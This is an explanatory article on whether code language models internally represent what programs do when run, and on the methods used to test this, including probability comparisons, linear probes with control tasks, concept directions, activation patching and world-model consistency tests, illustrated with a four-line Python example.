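# How code language models represent what software does, and how that knowledge is tested

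## What it means for a code model to know how software behaves

A code model is a language model (a neural network that predicts text) whose training data includes large amounts of source code. Programmers use code models to complete lines, write functions and, as coding agents, edit whole projects over many steps. The models learn from the text of programs, but programmers ultimately care about what a program does when it runs. Researchers therefore ask whether the models also carry information about how programs behave, and how to test for it.

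### Text, state and trace

A program's text is the string of characters in its file. Its behaviour is everything that happens when it runs: the values it computes, what it prints, the errors it raises, and the time and memory it takes. One can easily change without the other changing. Here are four lines of Python, which the computer runs from top to bottom. The sign `=` stores the value on its right under the name on its left.

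```
x = 3
y = x + 2
x = y * 2
print(x - y)
```

This program prints 5. So does `print(5)`, which shares almost no text with it. Changing one letter in the first program's third line, so that the line reads `z = y * 2`, makes that program print -2.

The program state consists of the values of the variables, and the point the program has reached, at one moment of a run. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, give a wider definition that takes in everything characterising the computation at that instant, down to memory contents and processor registers. An execution trace is the sequence of states a program passes through on a given input. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, follow a standard theory of programming languages in taking the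 collection of all a program's traces as its meaning. The four lines take no input, so they have a single trace:

| Line just run | State | State for a reader who misses the update of x |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 3` | x is 3 | x is 3 |
| `y = x + 2` | x is 3, y is 5 | x is 3, y is 5 |
| `x = y * 2` | x is 10, y is 5 | x is 3, y is 5 |
| `print(x - y)` | prints 5 | prints -2 |

The mistake in the right-hand column is easy to make. Only the first line assigns x a number directly, and a reader who still uses that 3 on the last line computes 3 - 5. The correct values, 10 and 5, are harder to find because neither appears in the code, so the reader has to do the arithmetic and replace the old value of x.

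But a correct answer does not prove that the reader followed the run. By the last line x is always twice y, so the program prints the value of y whatever number the first line holds. A reader who lost track of x and repeated the value of y would also answer 5. Only the intermediate states distinguish that reader from one who followed the run, which is one reason so much of the research looks inside models as well as at their answers.

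### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current code models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The software around the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. These probabilities also give the probability of a whole text, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out: one multiplies together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. If the line `x = 3` is cut into three tokens, its probability is

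$$P(\text{x}) \times P(\text{=} \mid \text{x}) \times P(\text{3} \mid \text{x =})$$

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, the software picks a token from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

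Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers: 2,048 of them in the two models that Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, examined. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector and do not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

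$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. This vector is the hidden state of the token at that layer, and researchers call the running sum that the layers keep adding to the residual stream. After the last layer a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

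*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) points out that a model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so an experimenter has to choose which to examine. One common choice is the last token's hidden state, since attention gives it access to everything before it. Another is the average of the hidden states over all the tokens in the model's response.

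Suppose the model receives the four lines followed by the comment `# prints`. A good prediction puts a high probability on 5. Pretraining includes no instruction to keep track of x, and the model has no interpreter to run the code. But a hidden state that encoded "x is 10" would make the right prediction easier, and training favours whatever makes prediction easier. Silva and colleagues argue that a model can predict the next line of a function more easily if it has captured what the function does, which gives a reason to expect knowledge of programs even in models that nobody trained for it. This argument doesn't establish that a model has such knowledge, because it can also predict 5 from similar snippets in its training data.

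### The software world model, and two senses of "implicit"

Values of variables are only a small part of what a working programmer knows about software. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, use the term software world model for a model's internal account of how software behaves in general. In their view existing benchmarks mostly cover one slice of it, control flow, meaning which statements run, in what order, and what comes out. A full account would also cover:

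- builds: which versions of its libraries a project will pull in, and whether it will compile
- tests: which ones a given change will break, on a developer's machine or on the server that checks each change
- errors: whether a run will fail, and with what kind of exception
- resources: how long a run takes, how much memory it needs, and which lines are responsible
- deployment: how a service will act once it runs in its real environment, with that environment's settings and load
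- concurrency: what happens when several parts of a program run at the same time

Bogomolov and Zharov add workflows in which an agent moves between these within one repository. They tested part of the list themselves, mainly test results, time and memory.

A trace of variable values does not capture everything about how the four-line example behaves. The trace does not give the running time in milliseconds, and concurrency can change even the printed result. If two threads run the four lines at once and share x and y, one thread can set x back to 3 just before the other prints, and the output is -2. A model could follow every single-threaded program perfectly and still fail to account for this interaction between threads.

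The term "world model" also has a stricter and a looser sense. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, uses it for a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, where the action is the statement being run. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that the network represent the current state in some non-trivial way, whether or not it can simulate what happens next. Much of the evidence from hidden states bears on the looser sense.

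"Implicit" is more confusing because the literature uses it in two senses. Bogomolov and Zharov use it to describe how a model got its knowledge. They call a software world model implicit if it arose by itself from training on general code, and explicit if it came from training meant to produce it. Their example of an explicit one is the model in *CWM*, which the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained on execution traces because it believed that predicting source code line by line is not enough to learn what code does when it runs.

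Elsewhere, "implicit" describes how researchers test for the knowledge. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used it for facts about a described situation, such as whether a chest is empty, that a small classifier could recover from hidden states without the model having to answer a question. A related method measures the probabilities that the model gives to different texts. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared such probabilities with models' answers to direct questions about language and found that the answers were generally the worse measure. They concluded that a model's failure to answer does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. Tests that don't ask the model a question in words are better called "unprompted", so that "implicit" can be kept for how the model acquired its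 knowledge.

A study can be implicit in only one sense, as Bogomolov and Zharov's is. Most of the models they tested were not specially trained to simulate execution, so whatever they know counts as implicit by the paper's definition. But the study tests that knowledge explicitly, by prompting the model to predict what a given test will do and to return the answer in a fixed format. The paper mentions examining the models' internal states only as something others might try. Training a classifier on the hidden states of *CWM* would be the reverse, an unprompted test of knowledge that its makers deliberately trained into it. Jin and Rinard's study is implicit in both senses. They trained a model only on next-token prediction, with no intermediate program states in the training text, and then looked for those states inside it.

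The first sense is getting harder to apply to commercial models. Silva and colleagues note that after pretraining, developers commonly train code models further with feedback from compilers and test suites, and sometimes on execution traces. A model that was rewarded for passing tests during much of its training has learned from more than text, even if nobody meant to teach it to simulate programs. Whether its knowledge arose "spontaneously" is then a question of degree, which outsiders can't settle without knowing how the model was trained.

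### The case that models learn only surface patterns

The best-known argument against the possibility of such knowledge predates today's code models. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that no amount of training on form alone can teach a system meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages that two stranded islanders send each other. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but it cannot help when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" to actual sticks.

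Bender and Koller also give a version for programs. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They then imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and is asked to execute a program. They call this test patently unfair to make the point that the training data lacks the information the task requires.

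Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a function should return for a given input. They grant that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks unnecessary. A model that has to predict the token after `==` in `assert add(2, 3) == 5` gets a training signal about what `add` does, even if no one tells it that the line is a test. Worked examples in documentation provide the same kind of signal. So the premise of training on form without any inputs and outputs does not describe real collections of code, and it describes models with test-based training even less. It also does not describe Jin and Rinard's model, whose training text paired every program with examples of its inputs and outputs.

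In the same tradition, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves that systems trained on forms without their context end up with impoverished representations of what speakers intend. This result mostly does not apply to programs, because a program's output does not depend on what its author intended.

An empirical claim about what models do remains, and it doesn't depend on the argument from principle. Jin and Rinard state this claim, the surface-statistics hypothesis, for both natural and programming languages. It holds that models trained purely on form produce text only according to surface correlations in the training data, and that their apparent sophistication comes from the scale of the model and data. Bender and Koller were a little more generous, allowing that models pick up a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. *Beyond the Autoregressive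 Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternative model designs, makes a similar sceptical case for code. It argues that next-token prediction captures correlations between tokens and may miss what happens on execution, which would explain why models often write code that looks valid but crashes. The explanation is plausible, but crashing code is weak evidence for it, because people who understand programs also regularly write such code.

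The hypothesis is useful because it leads to predictions. A model that works by surface association should do well on programs that resemble its training data and make mistakes when a program's text suggests a different result from the one it produces when run, as with the two assignments to x. It also should not need a hidden state that holds the number 10.

### Three standards of knowing

Researchers can judge the claim that a model knows some fact about a program's run, such as that x is 10 at the last line, by three increasingly strict standards. Experiments cannot answer whether the model "really understands" code.

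The weakest is that the information can be read from the model. Li and colleagues give this a precise form. Let $w$ be a run of a program, $\alpha(w)$ the text that the model receives, and $f_1$ the computation from the text up to some hidden state. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the fact of interest, here the value of x. The model contains the fact if there is a simple function $g$, for example a linear one, such that

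$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

holds, at least approximately, across many runs. In practice researchers train $g$ on examples and call it a probe. The word "simple" carries much of the weight. The text of the four lines already determines that x is 10, so a sufficiently powerful $g$ could work out the answer from a mere copy of the text and the model would deserve no credit. Li and colleagues therefore add a condition: a representation counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers the fact from the model's input directly. They add another for the output side, since it is no surprise to find a fact inside a model whose task is to output that very fact.

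These conditions matter because a probe can succeed while using little of what the model computes. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed the state of simple stories, generated by a program according to fixed rules, from a model's middle layer with 98.1% accuracy. The same decoder reached 98.5% from the input vectors of the current sentence, before any layer had processed them. It could add up events from step to step by itself, so it hardly needed the model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found a milder version of the problem in well-known results on geography and history. Earlier researchers had predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from language models' hidden states. Barenholtz used static word vectors instead, which record only what other words a word tends to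 appear near, and they still accounted for 42 to 59% of the variation. The language models did considerably better, but static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries matched one model on places and another on death years. Neither study tested code, and word associations seem unlikely to yield the value of x after a reassignment. But the results do mean that reading a fact from a model counts against the surface-statistics hypothesis only when the same probe fails on something simpler.

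A stronger standard is that the model uses the information. A hidden state may encode a fact without affecting the model's output. Li and colleagues call a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and they illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network produce positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. The equivalent test for the four lines would be to find where the model represents x as 10 and change that value to 12. If the model uses the value to compute the answer, the prediction should move from 5 to 7. A change to some other wrong number would be much weaker evidence, since almost any damage to the model can produce a wrong answer.

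Information in a model can be in a state between merely present and used. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an answer that an outside classifier can recover from one that the model's own later layers can decode, and the second often comes many layers after the first. Philosophers also disagree about whether use belongs in the definition of representation. Harding requires that the system use the information to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every finding to one task and so makes it less general. For the practical question of whether a code model's answers rest on knowledge of the program's run, use is clearly the right criterion.

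The strongest standard is that the knowledge holds for unfamiliar programs. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing anything one would want to call a model of the game. They add that many disputes are really about whether good performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. The four-line program allows an easy first check. If 40 replaces 3, the program prints 42, while the reader who misses the update still answers -2. Renaming x to `total` doesn't change the program's behaviour, so the output should stay the same. Longer programs and unusual combinations of operations make harder checks.

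Most models probably meet this standard only partly. Li and colleagues allow for local world models, which work only for some kinds of input, and suspect that general-purpose systems have nothing better. They also mention a network trained on the board game Othello that contains a readable model of the board but relies on brittle rules of thumb for some of its predictions. A code model could well be similar, tracking variables in short arithmetic programs but relying on resemblance to familiar code in a large repository. Testing this is difficult because outside experimenters can rarely be certain that a program is unfamiliar to a commercial model. Developers train these models on much of the world's public code and seldom publish the list. Jin and Rinard avoided this problem by generating the entire training corpus themselves.

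## Ways to test a model's knowledge without asking it

A model can fail a question even though it has the relevant knowledge, as Hu and Levy concluded. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the word "grammatical" never appears in a model's training data. The model could still learn as much grammar as any other, but it would fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Unprompted tests avoid this problem by using the probabilities and hidden states that the model computes anyway. These tests require more access to the model than questions do. Normally only the developer of a commercial model can see its hidden states, so outside researchers mostly run these tests on models whose weights anyone can download.

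### Comparing probabilities

The simplest way to test a model without asking it a question needs only its output probabilities. The experimenter gives the model the four lines followed by `# prints`, then compares the probabilities of 5 and -2 as continuations. The correct output is 5, while -2 is the answer a reader would choose after missing the update of x. A model that has followed the run should give 5 the higher probability.

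The continuations may differ in length, because the software that cuts text into tokens often splits -2 into a minus sign and a 2. A text's probability is a product, and every further token shrinks it. Researchers who compare texts of different lengths therefore usually take an average. For a text $s$ made of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, the length-normalised log-likelihood is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

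Scores are zero or negative, and a score nearer zero means a likelier text. Hu and colleagues found that the average log-probability distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones somewhat better than the total did. But the average can be misleading for very short answers. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.30, the minus sign 0.40, and a 2 after the minus sign 0.50. The probability of the whole answer -2 is then 0.20, so 5 is likelier. But the average log-probability is -1.20 for 5 and -0.80 for -2, so the average wrongly ranks -2 first. The total is the better measure for answers this short, provided the experimenter also includes the probability of the line break that ends each answer. Otherwise, the score for 5 also covers longer answers that start with 5, such as 50 and 57.

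A more serious problem is that a probability reflects everything that makes a text likely, and correctness is only part of that. Hu and colleagues work this out for grammar. They treat the probability of a sentence as the product of a message $m$ that someone wants to convey and a variable $g$, which is 1 if the wording follows the rules of the language and 0 if it contains an error:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

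A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one if the ungrammatical sentence expresses a more common message. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. When sentences from five English datasets were pooled and ranked by probability, the AUC (the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one) never exceeded 0.75 under any of the scoring formulas tested. Yet the same models picked the right sentence about 80% of the time when the two differed only in the error. Pairing keeps the message nearly constant, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar.

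Program outputs have the same problem. Small positive numbers are common in comments and negative ones less so, and a model that had learned nothing else would prefer 5 to -2 after almost any program. Here too the remedy is a pair. With the original program as A and the version whose third line reads `z = y * 2`, which prints -2, as B, the experimenter can compute

$$D = \bigl[\log P(5 \mid A) - \log P(-2 \mid A)\bigr] - \bigl[\log P(5 \mid B) - \log P(-2 \mid B)\bigr]$$

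Any general bias toward 5 appears in both brackets and cancels out. If D is positive, the one-letter edit moved the probabilities in the right direction.

Since D measures the output itself, a positive D across many pairs would show that the model uses something that distinguishes the two programs, but not what it uses. A model could pass by answering with the value of y whenever the third line reassigns x, without ever representing x as 10. An experimenter can expose such shortcuts by varying the arithmetic, which also goes some way towards meeting the standard of unfamiliar programs. But output probabilities alone can't establish that a particular value is present inside the model.

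### Probes

A probe tests for one chosen fact in the hidden states, such as whether x is greater than y. To get the labels, the experimenter generates several thousand short programs and runs each in an interpreter that records every variable after every line. In the four-line example, the label is "no" after the second line, where x is 3 and y is 5, and "yes" after the third, where x is 10. A type checker can label some facts, such as whether x is an integer, without running the code. The experimenter then feeds the same programs to the model as text and saves the hidden state from one layer at the end of each line.

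The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h_i$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

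where $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual examples. The language model itself stays as it was.

Experimenters must score a probe on examples it has not seen, which is easy to get wrong with code. Hidden states from the same program resemble each other, and so do states from different solutions to the same programming exercise. If some of these states are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the exercise. Experimenters can prevent this by putting all states from the same exercise in the same set.

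Accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are unequal, because a probe that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time if 90% of the labels are "yes". AUC avoids this by measuring how often a "yes" case scores higher than a "no" case, and it needs no cut-off between the two answers. Suppose a probe gives two "yes" cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two "no" cases scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The "yes" case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Ties count as half, so a probe that always answers "yes" with the same score gets 0.5.

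Probes can recover distinctions that a model's probabilities barely reflect. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had written to illustrate real grammatical errors. Across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did. The result carried over to other languages, although the training sentences were English. On Swedish, with Google's Gemma-2-9B, AUC was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probability. Probability did better on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in plausibility. Probe scores and probabilities correlated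 only moderately, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the probe was merely tracking probability. They fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of 25 models. Probability is still often the better measure when the pairs are strictly matched, as it was for Wang and colleagues in Dutch and for Li and Kim in small models. Neither study tested code, but probability mixes causes there for the same reasons.

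By itself, a probe that beats simpler baselines shows only that the information is present in the model's representations. Testing the probe on new kinds of programs can also show that the information is still available there. Even a perfect accuracy score can't show that the model uses it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own learning and not from the model. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels to each distinct word and used it every time the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. Because these labels are random, a probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising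 its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, an early language model, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

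The probes are indistinguishable on the real task, but the control shows that the large network could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising words. The control can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so the first layer may lead only because it makes words easier to recognise.

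A control for the probe on x and y could randomly label each distinct line of code "yes" or "no", for example "yes" for every `x = y * 2` and "no" for every `y = x + 2`. A probe that scored 90% on the true labels and 86% on the random ones would mostly be recognising lines.

A control has to rule out the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would produce a success when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average. For code, Jin and Rinard's control re-runs the programs under altered rules. This goes further because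 the control's labels have the same structure as the real ones.

Selectivity has also been criticised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, even though the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective method compared. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. A hidden state identifies its word, and the word determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the hidden states, which accounts for a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. Selectivity remains the common remedy, but some descriptions overstate what it shows. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation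 encodes the property. High selectivity rules out the kind of memorisation built into the control, but the probe may still have found a different property of the program that correlates with the labelled one, such as its length.

### Concept directions

A cruder method than training a probe is to take averages. The experimenter collects hidden states from the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, computes the mean of each group, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and subtracts:

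$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, pointing from "no" to "yes". To score a new hidden state $h$, one first subtracts the overall mean $\bar h$ and then projects onto the direction:

$$\text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot (h - \bar h)$$

A positive score means "yes". For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the "yes" and "no" groups are the same size, the "yes" cases average (3, 2), and the overall mean is (1.5, 1.5). The "no" cases then average (0, 1), and the direction from the "no" average to the "yes" average is (3, 1). A new state at (3, 1) differs from the overall mean by (1.5, -0.5), so its score is 3 × 1.5 - 1 × 0.5 = 4, which means "yes".

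Li and Kim used this method because it gives the classifier little capacity to learn the distinction itself. They compared each result with directions computed from shuffled labels and counted a success only when the real direction was at least 5 points more accurate. Directions fitted on examples from linguistics papers succeeded on 13% of 67 test sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in a model with 14 billion. They also tested the word just before each sentence went wrong, where there should be no difference yet, and found none. The same check can be applied to the four-line program, where a direction for "x is greater than y" should not give a positive score before the third line has updated x.

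Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gives a second route. The experimenter makes matched pairs, such as the original program and the version with `z = y * 2`, and computes the difference $d_i$ between the two hidden states at the last line of each pair. The direction is the unit vector that captures as much as possible of these differences:

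$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

Because of the square, the order of subtraction within a pair doesn't matter. One can therefore use the method without knowing which member is the "yes", but then needs a few labelled examples to determine which end of the direction means "yes". Scoring works by projection as before.

Both methods pick up any difference between the groups, including unintended ones. In this pair, the edited version also contains an extra variable, z, and the direction may encode only that. Li and Kim found a similar problem in natural language. Their grammar directions succeeded on 56% of other grammar datasets but also on 11% of datasets about matters such as plausibility and truth, and they concluded that the directions mix grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability. It helps to vary the edits so that the fact of interest is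 the only consistent difference between the "yes" and "no" programs. Like probes, directions provide evidence about whether information is present, and testing a direction on a different kind of program from the one it was fitted on also provides evidence about generality.

### Interventions

The test of use requires a way to change the value of x inside the model. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model to another. Take a second program that differs from the four lines only in starting with `x = 4`. There y becomes 6, x becomes 12, and the program prints 6. The experimenter

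1. runs the model on this second program and saves its hidden states;
2. runs the model on the original, where x is 10 and y is 5;
3. during that run, replaces the hidden state at the end of the third line, at one layer, with the saved one; and
4. lets the remaining layers finish, and reads the model's probabilities for what the program prints.

If that hidden state carries the value of x and the model uses it, the model should now compute 12 - 5 and predict 7. Neither program prints 7, so the model could not have copied the number from a finished answer. A shift to 6 would mean that the patched state carried the second program's result, or its value of y as well as x. No change would be ambiguous, because the model might hold x at another token, or the value might already have passed to the last line at an earlier layer. Experimenters therefore repeat the procedure across tokens and layers.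 A useful control is to patch in a state from a differently written program in which x is also 10, which should leave the prediction at 5.

Patching replaces the whole vector, with everything in it. Steering changes one direction only. The experimenter adds a multiple of a concept direction to the hidden state,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ might be the mean hidden state when x is 12 minus the mean when x is 10, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often take the mean difference of the previous method as $v$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the hidden state ends up unlike anything the model normally produces and the output degenerates, so a fair test also adds a random direction of the same length, which should not move the answer to 7.

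The opposite operation, ablation, removes a direction. If the model's answer gets worse, it depended on something along that direction. If the answer doesn't get worse, the model may still have used the information, since it may be stored along other directions too. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point, that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. The title suggests training a new probe after the ablation to see whether it can still find the fact.

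Of these methods, interventions come closest to showing that a model uses the information, because they manipulate it, while a probe only observes it. Chen and colleagues' context-stripped decoding, in which the model's own later layers decode a hidden state without the program, falls between the two. The evidence covers only the programs tested, and finding out whether the model uses the same mechanism for a 300-line file would take much more work.

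### Consistency of the model's own continuations

All of these methods examine one fact at a time. Knowing the state of a program means something broader, that everything the program could do next follows from it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test that needs no hidden states. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should differ in at least one. With programs, the histories are the lines already run:

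| Lines so far | State | Result of `print(y)` | Result of `print(x - y)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = 3`, `y = x + 2`, `x = y * 2` | x is 10, y is 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `y = 5`, `x = 10` | x is 10, y is 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `x = 3`, `y = x + 2`, `z = y * 2` | x is 3, y is 5, z is 10 | 5 | -2 |

A model that tracks state should treat the first two rows alike whatever comes next. `print(y)` cannot distinguish the first row from the third, so a model could get it right every time without tracking the update to x. Only some continuations are informative, and Vafa and colleagues show that a test can go badly wrong if it ignores this. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 deep, until all are full. A "model" that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

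The scores use only informative continuations. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. Compression is the share of same-state history pairs for which the model accepts the same continuations after both histories. Distinction recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other.

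In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections, without a map. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
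|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the older measures, all the models have learned the city's street layout. A linear probe identifies the current intersection more than 90% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes gives a shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, that model usually allows different continuations after each, even though the valid continuations are the same. When the experimenters forced a random legal detour at 1% of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at half of the turns, its share fell to zero, while the model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time.

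A model with a correct map would also fail this test if it made occasional random errors, but such errors do not explain the failure here, at least for the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes, at the rate at which that model made them, and reconstructed a street map from the result. This map was far closer to Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the model's own routes, which had streets running in impossible directions. The researchers found a similar gap in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every one of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on compression.

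The test measures how the model uses its state, across many states at once, but it can't show where in the network a failure arises. Strictly, it applies only to systems with a finite number of states, such as street networks and board games. Short programs with bounded numbers qualify, and an interpreter can easily supply the true continuations, but programs in general can use unlimited memory. A program's state also determines only what the next line will do, not which line a programmer will write next. For example, someone who has just defined z will probably use it. A fair test for code should therefore supply the next line and compare the predicted results.

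### Objections to probing

The taxi models show that a probe can score above 90% on a model whose behaviour is incoherent. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for the same disconnect in 32 language models. They trained probes to recover which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others, then checked whether the models with the best probe scores were also the best at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. None of the three kinds of probe predicted overall performance to a statistically significant degree. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, probe scores correlated significantly with performance only for agreement between words like "herself" and their antecedents, and there a control probe trained on the similarity of word meanings did about as well.

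A modest relationship would be easy to miss among 32 models whose overall accuracies lie close together, but the researchers also compared individual sentences within each model, which avoids this problem. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", choosing "donate" over "donates" should depend on linking the verb to "guests". The probe's success or failure at recovering that link matched the model's success or failure at preferring the right verb in only 40 to 60% of cases. This is compatible with the success of Wang and colleagues, whose probe looked for grammaticality itself. The mismatch suggests either that the models don't base their choices on sentence structure as linguists describe it, even though that structure can be read from them, or that the probes read it badly. Probing for the value of x carries the same risk, because the model may reach its answer using something nobody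 thought to label.

Another objection is that linear probes and concept directions find a fact easily only if the model stores it along a straight line. According to *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024), earlier studies of code models assumed linear storage without checking. The paper tested this without training a classifier, by grouping hidden states into clusters that each belong to one label. Linear storage should produce as many clusters as labels. For relations such as "this variable's value was computed from that one", as y is from x in the second of the four lines, the paper reports usually finding about twice as many clusters as labels, and concludes that a simple probe is not sufficient.

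The results are less uniform than that. Four of eight models produced exactly five clusters when the task was to tell how far apart a keyword and a variable name are in the program's syntax tree, with five possible distances. The largest model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Refit the Probe* also offers some evidence against the objection, from small networks trained on state-tracking puzzles: replacing the linear probe with a non-linear one changed its main results little. Still, the objection is right about negative results, because if a linear probe fails to find x, the value may be there in another form. Switching to a more flexible probe doesn't easily solve this, because flexible probes did so well on Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

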